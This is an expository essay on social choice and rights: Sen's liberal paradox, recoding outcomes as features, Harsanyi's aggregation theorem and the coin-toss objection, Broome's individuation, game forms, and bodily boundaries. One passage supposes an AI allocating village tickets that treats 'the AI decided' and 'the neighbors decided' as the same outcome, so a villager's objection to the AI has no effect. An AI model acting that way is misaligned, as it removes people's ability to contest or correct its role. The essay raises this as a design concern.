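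One response is to weaken the right. Salles and Zhang's *Rights Revisited, and Limited* discusses a version in which society may not rank an outcome against the wishes of the person whose business it is, but may declare a tie. A rule that declares a tie whenever people disagree gives everyone this weaker right over every pair, but its ties are not transitive. "Lewd reads" ties with "nobody reads", which ties with "Prude reads", yet "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". If society's ties must be transitive as well as its strict preferences, the impossibility returns. The weaker right also protects less, because ranking pink and white walls as equally good gives society no reason to let anyone have pink ones.

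Another response is to give up the Pareto principle in cases like this because Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd is mere nosiness. Mongin's worry about agreement for conflicting reasons also applies, since Prude wants to deny Lewd the pleasure and Lewd wants to watch Prude squirm. But Sen recognized that if society has to look into people's reasons, the idea of a rule that works from their preferences is in doubt. Reasons are also hard to infer from a ranking, since Prude may be nosy or may sincerely fear what Lewd will do after reading the book.

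### Outcomes as lists of features

Sen's theorem doesn't require the pairs to be private. It would still apply if Ann were decisive over two outcomes that differ only in the color of Ben's walls. Even the book example is a doubtful case of privacy. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu 2006) points out that there is a single copy and only one man can have it, so someone must allocate it. The two men can't decide separately about their own reading.

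In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard made the idea of a private matter more exact by treating an outcome as a list of features *x* = (*x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where *x*₀ covers everything public and each other *x*ᵢ is the feature that belongs to person *i*. Person *i* is decisive over two outcomes if they differ only in *x*ᵢ. If every combination of features is a possible outcome, the set of outcomes is a Cartesian product.

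Salles and Zhang rewrite the book example in this form by letting each man read or not read, whatever the other does, which gives four outcomes. Prude ranks them, from best to worst, as "neither", "only Prude", "only Lewd" and "both". Lewd ranks them as "both", "only Prude", "only Lewd" and "neither". Each man is now decisive over two pairs, and there are two cycles instead of one. In the first, "neither" ranks above "only Prude", which ranks above "only Lewd", which ranks above "neither". In the second, "both" ranks above "only Prude", which ranks above "only Lewd", which ranks above "both". The fuller description makes it clearer what each man's right covers, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

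If the two men did as they liked, Prude would leave the book alone and Lewd would read it. Yet both would prefer "only Prude". This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading, Lewd reads the book, which Prude likes less than reading it himself, so Prude does better by waiving his right. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality — Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes the resulting system of rights as consistent with the Pareto principle and with every possible set of preferences.

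Gibbard also found a conflict that does not involve the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Here, "white-blue" means that Ann wears white and Ben wears blue.

- With Ben in white, Ann wants white, so white-white ranks above blue-white.
- With Ann in blue, Ben wants white, so blue-white ranks above blue-blue.
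- With Ben in blue, Ann wants blue, so blue-blue ranks above white-blue.
- With Ann in white, Ben wants blue, so white-blue ranks above white-white.

This returns to white-white, although each step concerns only one person's shirt and follows that person's wishes. The rights conflict with each other.

Game theorists know this situation as matching pennies. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, proves that no procedure giving the two people exactly these powers has an equilibrium. Whatever they are wearing, one of them will want to change. Peleg doesn't regard this as a paradox, because game theory has a standard solution in which both choose at random. If Ann and Ben each toss a coin, neither can improve their chances by doing anything else. But this solution changes the description of the outcomes that society chooses between, which must now include lotteries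 over shirts.

Pattanaik and Xu consider a narrower right, under which Ben is decisive over white-white and white-blue only when those are the only two outcomes available, perhaps because Ann's blue shirt is in the wash. The four rights then never apply together, since each covers a different set of available outcomes. Pattanaik and Xu think this fits the ordinary idea of a right better, because nobody expects many people's separate choices to add up to a coherent ranking. The narrower right also leaves open what society should choose when both of Ann's shirts are clean.

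### The same shirts described differently

Now suppose a model recodes the four outcomes using two features, Ann's color and whether the two shirts are the same color. Ann still owns the first feature, Ben owns the second, and whoever owns a feature still decides it.

| Features | Ann decides between | Ben decides between |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's color, Ben's color | white-white and blue-white; white-blue and blue-blue | white-white and white-blue; blue-white and blue-blue |
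| Ann's color, same or different | white-white and blue-blue; white-blue and blue-white | white-white and white-blue; blue-white and blue-blue |

Ben's pairs are the same as before, because with Ann's color fixed, changing whether the shirts match just means changing his shirt. Ann's pairs are new, even though her feature has the same name and the same two values. Her sphere consists of the pairs in which everything except her color stays fixed. That now means keeping fixed whether the shirts match, so when Ann's shirt changes from white to blue, Ben's has to change as well. Similarly, a partial derivative with respect to one variable depends on which other variables are held constant.

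The conflict over matching disappears. Ben prefers white-blue to white-white and blue-white to blue-blue, so each "different" outcome ranks above a "same" outcome. Ann decides only which color she wears, whether or not they match. A cycle would have to go from "different" to "same" and back, and Ben's preferences rule out the step back. They end up in different colors, as Ben wants, and Ann's wish to match has no effect.

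Suppose instead that Ann wants Ben to wear white, but Ben wants to wear blue. Neither cares what Ann wears.

- Ann decides between white-white and blue-blue, and she ranks white-white higher because Ben is in white.
- Ben decides between blue-blue and blue-white, and he ranks blue-blue higher.
- Ann decides between blue-white and white-blue, and she ranks blue-white higher.
- Ben decides between white-blue and white-white, and he ranks white-blue higher.

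The ranking is therefore circular, with white-white above blue-blue, blue-blue above blue-white, blue-white above white-blue, and white-blue above white-white. Under the original description this disagreement causes no such problem, because Ann is indifferent about every pair she decides, and Ben wears blue.

| Quarrel | Ann's color, Ben's color | Ann's color, same or different |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wants to match, Ben wants to differ | Cycle | Ben gets his way |
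| Ann wants Ben in white, Ben wants blue | Ben gets his way | Cycle |

Ann has a right only over the color of her own shirt, but it now lets her change Ben's clothes, even if Ben has no right to decide "same or different." One can fairly object to Ben's new right, because a comparison between two people's shirts belongs to both of them or to neither. But if "same or different" becomes a public feature that nobody owns, Ann still decides between white-white and blue-blue, because those outcomes still differ only in her color. What falls within a person's private sphere therefore depends on the whole set of features used to describe the outcomes, including the features that belong to other people or to nobody.

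The problem also affects a restriction on rights that Gibbard considered. Under this restriction, a person is decisive over their own feature only if their preference about it is unconditional, meaning that it stays the same whatever the other features are. This removes the original cycle because Ann's preference is conditional. She wants white when Ben is in white and blue when he is in blue. But a preference can be unconditional in one description and conditional in another. If Ben simply wants to wear blue, his preference is unconditional when the features are the two shirt colors. After the recoding, he wants "different" when Ann is in white and "same" when she is in blue, so his preference is conditional and he loses the right to act on it, even though his taste in shirts hasn't changed.

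### Looking for the right features

A 1995 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, summarized in the University of Warwick's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*, identifies when people's rights are compatible. Society can generally respect everyone's rights if the rights concern independent components of the outcome and each person is indifferent to how others use theirs. These conditions are also necessary except in rare special cases, whether or not society follows the Pareto principle.

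A weighted sum of utilities shows why the conditions are sufficient. If only Ann's feature changes, nobody else's utility changes, so a sum with positive weights rises or falls with hers. The same holds for everyone else, so each person is decisive over their own feature. The sum also satisfies the Pareto principle, and it never produces a cycle because it gives each outcome a single number. This is consistent with Sen's theorem, which covers rules that must work for every set of preferences, including preferences about other people's features.

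Hammond's independence condition rules out some descriptions of personal features, but it does not always single one out. With a single copy of the book, "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads" can't both happen, so the two men's reading is not independent. But both descriptions of the shirts satisfy the condition, because Ann can wear either color whichever color Ben wears, and she can wear either color whether or not the shirts match.

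The indifference requirement matters more. If Ann and Ben each care only about their own shirt, the two colors meet the condition. "Ann's color" and "same or different" do not, because Ben minds whether Ann chooses white-white or blue-blue. This seems right. If Ann instead cares only about her own color and Ben only about looking different from her, only the recoded description meets the condition, since Ben doesn't mind which color Ann wears as long as the difference stays fixed. And if Ann wants Ben in white while he wants blue, no choice of features satisfies the condition, because they care about the same thing and want opposite results. Hammond concludes that society can respect all rights only in exceptional cases. His conditions specify when rights are compatible, but not which rights Ben has when someone objects to his shirt.

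Igersheim (2006), in *Invoking a cartesian product structure on social states*, uses the product form to look for new ways out of both Sen's and Gibbard's paradoxes. Igersheim considers it a suitable way to describe rights because it separates out the personal features in each outcome. This is an advantage over Sen's original framework, in which any pair of outcomes can be assigned to anyone. Salles and Zhang likewise say that nothing in the original framework guarantees that the pairs are personal, whereas a "suitable" Cartesian product does. That guarantee depends on which product is chosen and who is assigned each feature. The four outcomes have three natural two-valued features: Ann's color, Ben's color and whether they match. Any two of these give a valid Cartesian product, just as any two of the three questions in the garden vote gave a complete ballot. There are six ways to assign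 one feature to Ann and another to Ben, and one of the six lets each of them decide the color of the other's shirt.

A more promising test is what each person can change alone. Ann can get from white-white to blue-white by changing her own shirt, but to get to blue-blue, someone has to change Ben's too. This seems to depend on who is wearing what, not on the model's vocabulary. The test also fits Pattanaik and Xu's view that rights over religion, diet or dress make little sense apart from people's own separate decisions. That view leads toward defining rights as permitted actions.

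What people can change depends on the procedure. Peleg compares two people choosing their shirts at the same time with the second person choosing after seeing the first person's shirt. If Ben chooses second, he can guarantee that his shirt matches Ann's or that it differs, which he can't do if they choose at the same time. He then controls "same or different" as firmly as he controls his own color. If he has decided to copy Ann, her choice is between white-white and blue-blue. But Ben can stop copying her, whereas the rule based on the recoded features requires society to follow Ann's preference between those two outcomes whatever Ben wants.

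Having the power to do something also doesn't give someone the right to do it. Pattanaik and Xu mention warlords who are free to kill people in conflict areas, although nobody has a duty to let them. A surgeon operating on Ann has the power to take her kidney, but not the right. Control may help show that Ann's shirt is a separate feature from Ben's, but someone still has to decide that it belongs to her.

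### Private spheres without features

It might be better to define a private sphere without using features. Nakamura does this with a condition called Liberalism, again using the color of a person's shirt as the example. Under this condition, society should respect a person's preference between outcomes when everyone else is indifferent between them. Because the definition mentions only outcomes and preferences, recoding can't affect it. Changing the features used to describe white-white and blue-blue doesn't change whether Ben is indifferent between them.

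If Ann and Ben each care only about their own shirt, the definition gives each of them the right to choose it, without anyone having to decide in advance that shirts are personal. It doesn't give Ann the right to choose between both wearing white and both wearing blue, because Ben cares which color he wears.

The problem arises when people have preferences about one another's affairs. If Ann wants Ben to wear white, she is not indifferent between white-white and white-blue, so that pair is no longer in Ben's private sphere. He loses the right to choose his shirt merely because Ann has an opinion about it. If Ann wants to match and Ben wants to differ, neither has the right to choose their own shirt.

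The case is stranger if Ann cares only about Ben's shirt and Ben cares only about Ann's. Ben is then indifferent between any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, so the definition makes Ann decisive over it, and likewise makes Ben decisive over hers. Ben should still have the right to choose his own shirt if he starts to prefer blue tomorrow, even if the arrangement does no harm today because each gets the only thing they care about. Under this definition, he would regain that right only if Ann had stopped caring what he wears.

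Sen had already attacked a similar idea in 1971. Hillinger and Lapham had argued that liberalism does not generally presume in favor of free choice when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Sen called this kind of liberalism an "empty box" because it would defend a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected, and would not address minority rights or privacy. Such a liberalism is also redundant if society accepts the Pareto principle in a form that allows some people to be indifferent. If Ben prefers blue and nobody else minds, that principle already ranks blue above white. Nakamura's condition is likewise weaker than the version of the Pareto principle in the same paper, and Nakamura presents it as one part of what unanimity requires.

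Liberalism is also weak because it lets society ignore a person's preferences. Nakamura proves that Liberalism, combined with unanimity about outcomes that involve no uncertainty, leads to a weighted sum of utilities in which some weights may be zero. If Ben's weight is zero, society is indifferent about the color of his shirt. Liberalism allows this because it only forbids society to rank the outcomes against his wishes. This is much like the right to a tie that Salles and Zhang discuss. When people's beliefs differ, Liberalism can even make a zero weight unavoidable, and the private sphere of anyone with zero weight has no influence on the collective ranking.

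Much more is at stake with Ann's kidney. Ben would gain 7 if the surgeon took it, so he is not indifferent between Ann keeping her kidney and losing it by force. That choice is therefore outside Ann's private sphere. She would be decisive only over a contrived pair of outcomes, such as one in which Ben gets the kidney but also loses something worth exactly 7 to him. The decision about her kidney would be hers if nobody needed one, but in that case nobody would be trying to take it.

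The obvious repair, ignoring people's preferences about matters that are none of their business, requires the facts about ownership that the definition was meant to do without. Ben's interest in Ann's kidney would not count against her right to keep it, and Ann's views on Ben's shirt would not count against his. To exclude these preferences, a planner needs to know that the kidney is Ann's and the shirt is Ben's.

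## Consent, fairness and procedure as parts of an outcome

Ann's kidney ends up in Ben's body whether she donates it or a surgeon takes it without her consent. A description of the outcome can include a lot of the history that separates the two cases, or none of it. How much it includes matters even when nobody owns the thing in dispute.

### A ticket and a coin

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many people take as an argument for adding up utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, set out its assumptions. Each person's preferences and society's preferences follow expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. Society is also indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. From these assumptions, Harsanyi concluded that society's utility must be a weighted sum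 of individual utilities.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example about two people and one indivisible good. Suppose the village has one concert ticket, which Ann and Ben want equally. The village can give the ticket to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

| | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the ticket | 1 | 0 | 1 |
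| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sum is the same for both policies, although many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. Changing the weights can't make the toss better than both outright gifts, because its value is always halfway between theirs. If Ben's utility counts for more, for example, giving him the ticket outright beats the toss.

The sum is the same for the toss and for either gift because the table doesn't distinguish getting the ticket as a gift from winning it in a toss. Suppose Ann and Ben would each mind losing less if they had had a fair chance, so that losing a toss is worth 0.2 and missing out without one is worth 0. The toss is now worth 0.6 to each, for a total of 1.2, while either gift totals 1. All of Harsanyi's assumptions still hold, but "Ann wins the toss" is now a different outcome from "the village gives Ann the ticket", so indifference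 between the two gifts no longer fixes the value of the toss.

This works only because Ann and Ben care about the toss. If neither of them does, society must be indifferent between Ann's winning the ticket and Ann's receiving it as a gift, and the total for the toss falls back to 1. A planner could add a bonus for fairness anyway, but might then go against everyone's wishes. Suppose the planner adds 0.3 to the total for any toss, and the village could also sell the ticket and split the money, which is worth 0.6 to each of them. Ann and Ben both prefer the sale to a toss worth 0.5 each, but the planner scores the toss at 1.3 and the sale at 1.2. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, gives the same warning about adding a term for equality to an AI's goals. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humans would want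 if they knew more and thought more clearly.)

Epstein and Segal keep the outcomes as they are but drop the requirement that society's preferences follow expected utility theory. If society is indifferent between two options, but some people prefer one and some the other, they require society to prefer an even lottery between the two. Together with their other conditions, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is *a* + *b* + *ab*, where *a* and *b* are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Giving the ticket to either person outright scores 1, a fair coin scores 1.25, and a coin that favors Ann by two to one scores about 1.22. The fair coin scores highest even if Ann and Ben care only about the ticket.

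But suppose the coin lands in Ann's favor, and the planner reconsiders its options before handing over the ticket. Giving it to Ann scores 1 and tossing again scores 1.25, so the planner tosses again, and it will never hand over the ticket. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance. That means distinguishing Ann's getting the ticket after a toss from her getting it without one, a distinction this approach left out.

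### The end result and how it came about

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls the end result alone a *culmination outcome* and the result together with the process that led to it a *comprehensive outcome*. Sen argues that people's preferences may depend on the process, including who does the choosing. A theory of maximizing behavior can allow for this, but only by dropping some of the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume.

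*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an earlier example of Sen's that shows which regularities are at stake. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle if an outcome is only the fruit you take. The cycle disappears if an outcome also includes what your friend is left with, because taking the big apple and leaving the orange is then a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the small apple.

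Arrow similarly says, in a passage quoted in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008), that the process by which society chooses can be one of the variables that define a social state. Someone might prefer to reach a certain distribution of goods through the market rather than through government rationing. A social state that includes the process can distinguish between selling a garden and losing it to a thief.

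### Splitting without limit

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome saw a danger in allowing such distinctions freely. His example, which Mamou also discusses, is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But if the choice is between staying home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying home would make him look like a coward. Maurice can avoid the charge of inconsistency by treating staying home as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative. His ranking, from best to worst, is then staying home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying home instead of going mountaineering.

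This trick works for any set of pairwise choices. Labelling each option with the alternative it was up against turns three options into six outcomes. Each outcome appears in only one choice, so no chain of choices can return to where it started. Even someone who chose at random would satisfy transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices.

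A planner could defend a majority cycle over *A*, *B* and *C* in the same way, by saying that "*A* instead of *B*" and "*A* instead of *C*" are different outcomes and that the majority is consistent. But when all three options are available, the planner still has to pick one, and the new labels don't help with that choice.

Moral philosophers call their version of this technique *consequentializing*. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to turn a theory of duties into a theory of this form by ranking outcomes so that the two theories agree about which acts are right. James Dreier's method, quoted in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011), is to take whatever the theory treats as relevant about an act and count it among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids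 breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids breaking them whatever the benefits, the ranking puts avoiding a broken promise ahead of every other good.

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* quotes Dreier's thesis that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act, but says the more important question is whether anyone should make the conversion. If every view has such an equivalent, "maximize the good" may mean no more than "do what is right". Brown argues that consequentialism still has some content, even if an outcome is a whole world. It requires a single ranking of worlds for everyone, so a theory that gives different people different aims has no consequentialist equivalent. Neither does a theory that allows dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, because one of the available worlds will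 be at least as good as the others.

The need for a single ranking limits how far the description of outcomes can protect consent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. On the common-sense view he should keep it, but on a ranking that merely counts broken promises he should break it, because one broken promise is better than two. Similarly, if a ranking treats each forced transplant as a very bad consequence, a surgeon who can prevent two of them by performing one should go ahead. Increasing the penalty doesn't change this, because it counts once against operating and twice against refusing. Including the lack of consent in the description of an outcome therefore gives weight to Ann's interest, but it does not forbid anyone to operate on her.

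Consequentializers usually deal with Abe by giving each person a separate ranking. Abe is specially responsible for his own promises, so his ranking puts his own broken promise below two broken by others. This is harder with a collective ranking, which is supposed to serve everyone whose preferences went into it. An aggregation rule could produce one ranking for the surgeon and another for the hospital manager, but it would then need information about who was going to act as well as what people wanted.

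### Broome's test for telling outcomes apart

Broome's answer to the emptiness problem is to limit splitting. Mamou reconstructs the argument in seven steps:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they are not transitive over home, Rome and the mountains.
3. If Maurice splits "home" in two, his preferences become transitive.
4. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules nothing out, which is unacceptable.
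5. Rationality must therefore limit which splits people may make, or require them to be indifferent between some of the resulting outcomes.
6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either limit. Moderate Humeans, who take their name from David Hume, hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another.
7. Moderate Humeans must therefore accept any pattern of choices at all.

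Broome's argument is directed against the Humean, but its fifth step matters most for describing outcomes. That step could use either of two rules. Under the *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the *requirement of indifference*, any difference can make two outcomes distinct, but people must be indifferent between them unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one.

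Both rules can recognize the importance of the coin toss. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains Broome's view that fairness means treating equal claims equally. If Ann and Ben have equal claims to the ticket and only one of them can have it, a toss at least gives them equal chances. Ben therefore has a reason to prefer losing a toss to missing out without one, and the two outcomes are distinct. It would be hard to find a similar reason for preferring to lose the toss of a penny rather than a dime.

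The two rules lead to the same choices when the planner applies them correctly, but a mistake is worse under the principle of individuation. A planner who wrongly thinks that nobody could have a reason to care about the toss will merge the outcomes and lose the record of whether a toss took place. Under the requirement of indifference, the description keeps both outcomes, so the planner can correct the mistake later by reranking them.

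Dreier thinks that Broome's limits are too strict. He would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and the alternative of staying home. One sign that he does would be that he ranks staying home when the alternative is Rome above mountaineering, even though he could never face that choice. Mamou answers with Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed home. The difference that matters to her is between two ways of going to Rome, so a question about two ways of staying home would not reveal it.

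Mamou rejects Broome's sixth step instead. He argues that decision theory takes a description as given and assumes that the description already includes everything the person cares about. A moderate Humean can therefore leave the choice of description to a separate theory, which nobody has yet developed. Mamou also notes that decision theory can show that a detail is superfluous, such as the temperature of a room that is equally warm in every outcome, but can never show that a description leaves out something that matters. This argument may rescue the moderate Humean, but it doesn't help a planner who has to write the description. Mamou accepts that the dispute about irrational preferences could start again at that stage.

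### Who decides what is rational to care about

The person affected is the obvious choice to apply Broome's test. Ben knows better than anyone whether he minds missing out on a toss. He could exaggerate how much he minds to get the ticket, but any rule that relies on what people report has that problem.

Researchers who study decisions often make the judgment themselves. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people choose between programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same programs are described by how many people will die, most prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. Researchers usually call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes "saved" and "not die" describe the same outcome and that people care only about the number of deaths. That seems fair for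 the disease, but a researcher could just as easily decide that people should care only about who gets the ticket, and then count Ben's wish for a toss as an error.

An AI that applied the test would sometimes be judging its own role. Suppose an AI allocates the village's tickets, and Carla would rather have her neighbors toss a coin for them, even if her chances are the same either way. Her preference is about who chooses, which Sen expressly counts as part of the process. If the AI decides that this preference is irrational and treats "the neighbors decided" and "the AI decided" as the same outcome, Carla's objection to the AI can have no effect. The AI could do this without trying to keep its role, for example because it learned from records that show who got each ticket but not how.

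The village could instead require the AI to keep any distinction that an affected person says is important, and to argue openly when it thinks people should be indifferent. This would make descriptions longer, and the dessert example showed that a more detailed description can change a group's answer without bringing it closer to the right one. People might also insist on ugly distinctions. For example, a villager might say that losing the ticket to someone of another religion is worse than losing it to someone of her own. Many people would want the AI to ignore that distinction, and Broome's test allows this. But "rational" then means something close to "morally acceptable", and the village has good reason to want a say in what counts as morally acceptable.

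### Rights as permitted actions

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that rights should not be part of society's ranking. People exercise their rights as they choose, which settles some features of the world, and society then ranks only the possibilities that remain. On this view, nobody needs to rank "Ann keeps her kidney" above "a surgeon takes it", because the surgeon is not allowed to take it.

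Several economists developed versions of this idea. In all of them, according to McQuillin and Sugden's *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (2009), a right connects the actions that the rules allow with the results that follow, and people's preferences play no part in defining it. Peter Gärdenfors (1981) described rights as the powers of people and groups to restrict the result to a certain set of outcomes. Robert Sugden (1985) treated them as properties of a decision-making procedure. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) used a *game form*, which lists each person's allowed actions and the result of every combination of them.

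Gaertner and his coauthors objected to Sen's idea that a person with a right must be decisive over some pair of outcomes. In their example, as Pattanaik and Xu explain it, two people each choose a white or blue shirt. Neither knows what the other wants, and each cautiously picks the color whose worst possible result is less bad. With certain preferences, both wear white, although the second person would rather have worn blue next to the first person's white. By Sen's definition this violates the second person's right, yet both people freely chose their own shirts. If each had instead picked the color that offered the best possible result, then with the same preferences the first person would have worn white and the second blue. A rule that works only from preferences cannot give both results, so it cannot fully describe a right to choose one's own shirt.

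### Who writes the list of actions

A game form protects only the interests that its list of actions was written to protect. Suzumura and Yoshihara give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The smoker would most like to smoke alone and would least like not to smoke. The non-smoker would most like to stay in clean air, and would rather leave than sit in the smoke. The train company can choose between two game forms:

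| | What the smoker may do | What the non-smoker may do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to smoke | Smoke or not | Stay or leave | The smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves |
| Right to clean air | Smoke only with permission | Give or refuse permission, and stay or leave | Nobody smokes and both stay |

Each result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither passenger could do better by changing only their own action. The passengers, their preferences and the possible results are the same under both game forms, so the company decides who gets their way by writing the list.

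Sen made this point in a 1992 reply that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote. Gaertner and his coauthors had themselves asked how a society decides which actions are admissible for each person. Sen answered that the relation between their approach and his own depends on that question, and that people should not be too impressed by the form of game forms without looking at what goes into them. For instance, a company that forbids smoking without permission presumably does so because of what the other passenger would have to breathe, which is a reason about outcomes.

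Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society should choose the game form democratically, and they identify conditions under which a reasonable rule for doing so exists. Each person ranks pairs consisting of a game form and the result it would lead to, and the rule combines these rankings to select the game form within which people then act. But a result combined with the procedure behind it is a comprehensive outcome in Sen's sense. The proposal therefore moves rights from the ranking of ordinary results to a ranking of systems of rights, where someone again has to decide how much of the procedure to describe.

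Game forms do not remove the conflict in Sen's 1970 theorem either. Suzumura and Yoshihara report that *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) showed that several natural versions of the conflict return. In the prisoner's dilemma between Prude and Lewd, for example, their separate choices lead to a definite result, so there is no cycle, but both men would prefer a different one.

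### What counts as one action

A list of permitted actions sometimes has to describe more than what people physically do. Pattanaik and Xu show this with the example of an employer who may fire workers, but not because of their religion. If the list contains only "fire" and "keep", allowing the employer to fire a worker doesn't protect her from being fired for her religion, and forbidding it protects her even if she never does any work. The list has to distinguish firing her for her religion from firing her for laziness. As Pattanaik and Xu say, this solves the problem only by building motives into the description of actions. Distinguishing actions by motive is the same method as splitting an outcome according to how it came about.

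A description of outcomes can also list the employer's plans instead of single actions. An employer might plan to fire a worker whatever her religion, to keep her whatever her religion, to fire her only if she is Hindu, or to fire her only if she is Muslim. The right to practice a religion rules out the plans that depend on her religion. But plans are hard to observe. If a Hindu worker loses her job, nobody can see whether the employer would have kept her had she been Muslim.

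Even complete knowledge of the plans may not settle whether someone has violated a right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a country that has just given women the right to go out alone. A wife knows that her husband would punish her for going out, and she stays home. Staying home is worth 100 to her, and going out and being punished is worth 10. If going out safely would be worth only 40, she would stay home even without the threat, and Pattanaik and Xu doubt that her husband has actually violated her right, though his plan makes them uneasy. If it would be worth 120, she stays home only because she fears him, and they conclude that he has violated it. The rules, plans and observed behavior are the same in both cases. Only her preferences differ, and a game form excludes preferences by definition.

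Gärdenfors's description in terms of powers also leaves out whether people keep their freedoms after they sign a contract. McQuillin and Sugden give an example, loosely based on Friedrich Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*, about a mine owner who wants his workers to go to church. Under one system of rights, the employment contract can require a worker to attend, and after signing he cannot stop without the owner's agreement. Under the other, he can always decide for himself. Yet everyone starts with the same powers under both systems. The worker can stay unemployed, with or without going to church, the owner can refuse to hire him, and together they can bring about employment with or without church.

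A full game form could show this, but McQuillin and Sugden think it includes too much. To describe a right to make contracts, it would have to specify every offer and counteroffer the parties could make, although many ways of bargaining respect the same right. They propose an intermediate description with enough detail to show whether people keep a right after making an agreement. If Ann signed a donor form on Monday and changed her mind on Tuesday, something like it would be needed to show whether she could still refuse. Before she signs, she can keep her kidney by refusing, and she and the surgeon can arrange a transplant by agreeing. Both statements are true whether or not she could still refuse after signing.

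## Where the body and property begin and end

The dispute over Ann's donor form rests on the assumption that everyone knows which parts of the world are hers. Many people would sum up her protection in the rule that no one may cross a person's boundary without consent. Applying this rule does not require a ranking of outcomes or a long list of permitted actions, but it does require a description of where Ann ends and what counts as a crossing. The rule protects very different things depending on that description.

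### Kidneys, fumes and photons

In his 1974 book, which treats rights as limits on what society may choose, Nozick imagines a line around each person in "moral space". Followers of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke hold that natural rights determine where the line runs, and that the size of a crossing doesn't affect whether it violates a right. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, quotes Nozick's remark that in this tradition even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

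This strictness is a large part of the view's appeal. Nobody may take Ann's kidney for someone who needs it more, and we can say so without comparing that person's gain with Ann's loss. But Sobel asks what happens if cars, planes and lawnmowers all give off a pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year, without their consent. If the size of the harm is irrelevant, justifying one itch takes as much social good as justifying the theft of a kidney. A trip that makes a thousand people itch is then as hard to justify as stealing a thousand kidneys.

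The economist David Friedman uses light as an example. In the philosopher Michael Huemer's version, quoted by Econlib (2014), firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbor's house violates the neighbor's property rights, but turning on a lamp does not. Physically, the two acts differ only in the number and energy of the photons that arrive next door. Breathing out also sends carbon dioxide onto the neighbor's property.

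Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that Lockean theories are too strict about pollution and may also be too lax about risk. If someone points a revolver at Ben while he sleeps and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty, nothing touches him. A description that records only physical contact therefore gives this case the same outcome as one in which nobody came near him.

The table applies the rule under three descriptions of a person's body.

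| What happens | Missing organs and limbs | Injuries a doctor could find | Every physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon takes Ann's kidney | Crossing | Crossing | Crossing |
| Factory fumes scar Ben's lungs | None | Crossing | Crossing |
| A stranger strokes Carla's hair while she sleeps | None | None | Crossing |
| Ann's bonfire warms Ben's face across the fence | None | None | Crossing |

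The rule lets the factory ruin Ben's lungs under the coarsest description and forbids bonfires, lamps and breathing under the finest. The middle column seems sensible except that it allows the stranger to go to Carla's bed and touch her hair. Most people would forbid the stranger's act and allow the bonfire, but the two get the same answer in every column. Measuring physical effects more precisely wouldn't help distinguish them, since the bonfire may well deliver more energy to Ben's face than the stranger's hand does to Carla's hair.

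Critics usually raise this problem against libertarians, who hold that people own themselves as they own property. The subtitle of Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) points out that others face it too. Anyone who thinks Ann has a strong right over her body has to explain why a scalpel violates it but a particle of car exhaust in her lungs does not.

### Setting a minimum size

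One remedy is to count only significant crossings, but Friedman asks who decides which ones are significant. If Ben's right over his land is absolute, he decides, and he may object to the lamp. If other people may ignore his objection because the damage is small, they are judging the crossing by its consequences, which the right was supposed to make unnecessary.

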